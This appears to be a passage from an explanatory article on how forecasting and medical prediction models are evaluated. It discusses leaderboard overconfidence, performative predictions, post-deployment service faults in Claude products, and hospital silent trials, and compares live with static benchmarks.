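A model that copies market prices, as GPT-4.5 seemed to do on ForecastBench, adds nothing to what human forecasters know. It may still score higher than a model that forecasts better unaided but can't find the price. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the market price, which the test can then give to every model. Few systems on ForecastBench have beaten the market, so detecting an improvement would probably take many questions. This method also works only where a market exists.

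Many questions can depend on a single event. In September 2024, many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who would win the American presidential election. Suppose every event in a test has a 90% chance if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A bold forecaster assumes the first candidate will win and answers 90% every time. Their expected score is 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, an average of 0.41.

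A leaderboard can reward overconfidence even if nobody intends it. A bold forecaster can do much worse than an honest one on average and still have an even chance of beating it. If ten such bold models guess independently, the chance that at least one of them beats the honest model is 99.9%. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers to "maximize my probability of winning". It is unclear whether current language models do this, because their forecasts are not very consistent with each other.

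Recording forecasts in advance ensures that forecasters don't already know the outcomes, but a bold forecaster can still score well by luck if a single event, such as an election, affects many of the questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that the same election doesn't affect them all. A live benchmark needs years to do this, while a backtest is faster but brings back the risk that information about the outcomes leaks to the model.

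The mix of topics can also be unrepresentative. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict, and only 297 concerned health or biology. Questions from prediction markets reflect what the markets' users like to bet on, such as sport and cryptocurrency prices. Researchers can get a broader mix by writing questions from news reports, but these reports rarely mention that something didn't happen when no one expected it to.

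Some measures can favour the less useful forecast. Suppose 100 cardinals could become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one succeeds. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is more useful but less well calibrated. Its Brier score is better, but only slightly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better). Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several measures, so there may be no single winner.

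Mistakes in recording outcomes also distort scores. If a benchmark records 2% of outcomes wrongly, a forecaster who correctly believes an event has a 0.1% chance gets the best expected score by answering about 2%. Someone who used that answer to decide whether to insure against a disaster would overestimate the risk about twentyfold.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on deployed forecasts, and their actions can change what happens. For example, if drivers hear that a route will be fastest, many may take it and cause a traffic jam. Researchers call such forecasts performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining may not solve the problem, because people then respond to the new model and the data change again.

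Sometimes no correct forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. In this simplified example, there are always many cases without distancing, and distancing always prevents this. A forecast of 80% therefore leads officials to act and keep cases low, while after a forecast of 20% they do nothing and there are many cases. Every possible forecast is wrong, and the best possible Brier score is 0.25, from a forecast of 50%.

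Forecasters can avoid this by making conditional forecasts, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. But officials either act or don't, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules then don't reliably reward correct forecasts. For example, a forecaster might score better by steering officials towards the policy with the more predictable result. Forecasters can also predict only a short time ahead, before policy can have much effect, but such forecasts are less useful for planning.

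In medicine, warnings that lead to successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If treatment saves half of the 60, only 30 deteriorate, and the measured share of correct warnings falls from 60% to 30%. Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct warnings was about 65% below its true value, although the model was as good as before.

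A hospital could withhold warnings for randomly chosen patients and measure accuracy on them, but those patients might get worse care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example, adding back 30 bad outcomes restores the share to 60%. This method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

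A harmful model can also keep a good score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although they would have benefited most. More of them die early, as the model predicted, so its AUC stays high.

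They also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes at all. Steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that a medical model is useful. To find that out, a hospital has to compare how patients fare with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial, which is slow and expensive.

Forecasts of emergency visits are less vulnerable, because adding a nurse to the rota doesn't change how many patients arrive. They would become more vulnerable if the hospital redirected ambulances whenever the model predicted a busy day.

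### Changes after launch

Garza and colleagues test only models with published weights, which they run themselves. Many users pay for a hosted service, whose provider can change the model, the surrounding software or the computers that run it.

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently lowered the quality of responses from Anthropic's Claude models. Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained odd characters or broken code. In the worst hour, the faults affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, and the company admitted that they had gone unnoticed internally for too long, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports.

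Intermittent faults are hard to detect with an ordinary test. Suppose a fault affects 16% of requests and lowers the success rate on those by 20 percentage points. The overall success rate then falls by 3.2 points. If a model normally succeeds on 70% of tasks, its scores on two different sets of 500 tasks will differ by chance by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a later case involving its coding tool Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March 2026, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

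Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline, and found a 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' programs use to access its models. A live benchmark that used the API would have shown no decline. Even one that used Claude Code would have missed the bug unless it left sessions idle for an hour. A live benchmark can detect such changes only if it tests the service users receive, with the same settings and in similar conditions.

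Users can run a fixed set of their own tasks through the product every day. Because the tasks stay the same, a sustained drop in the score points to a change in the service rather than harder questions. Each run costs money, and the tasks cover only situations the user thought to include. Insisting on a fixed model version offers limited protection, because the 2025 faults were in the serving system.

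### Running a model silently

Before relying on a model, an organisation can run it alongside the current system and hide its predictions from staff. Hospitals call this a silent trial. The model receives the organisation's real inputs as they arrive, so the trial can reveal local faults that a public benchmark can't.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, it classified every kidney as obstructed.

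The patients in the trial were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for these differences helped only a little. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and an updated model scored 0.91 in another silent trial. A live benchmark that supplied every image as a JPEG would have missed this fault.

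*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) points out that silent trials can also show whether a system fits into daily work and help staff choose its warning thresholds. But they take time. How long depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. The first forecasts of next-day emergency visits can be scored within a day or two. If an outcome affects 2% of patients and a clinic sees 50 patients a week, collecting 100 cases takes nearly two years.

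Hospitals also have little guidance on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found the trials' methods and measures vary greatly.

In a silent trial, staff can't see the predictions, so the trial can't show what will happen when they act on them. To find out, a hospital group could introduce the model at some sites before others and compare the results. This takes even longer and exposes some patients to a model whose effects are uncertain.

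### What static tests do better

Static tests can cover far more data than live ones. TS-Arena's 2025 replay had 3.9 million values to forecast, all from the energy sector, while the static benchmark GIFT-Eval has over 300 million data points from many fields. TS-Arena's organisers see the two kinds of benchmark as complementary, and say that static ones offer breadth and allow controlled analysis.

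Designers of static tests can also collect rare cases from decades of records. They could assemble 20 severe flu waves from different cities and years, whereas a live benchmark that followed one city might need decades to include as many.

Developers need static tests for quick, repeatable comparisons. After changing a model, they can run the old and new versions on identical data the same afternoon. On a live benchmark, both versions would have to run side by side for weeks or months. Other researchers can also rerun a static test to check for mistakes.

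Archives of past rounds, such as TS-Arena's, make live benchmarks partly repeatable, but each release becomes a static test set once published. For example, researchers can't fairly test a model trained on data up to June 2026 on rounds from January to March that year, because its training data may include the outcomes. Each new generation of models needs newer rounds, and researchers still have to trust developers' statements about when the training data ended.
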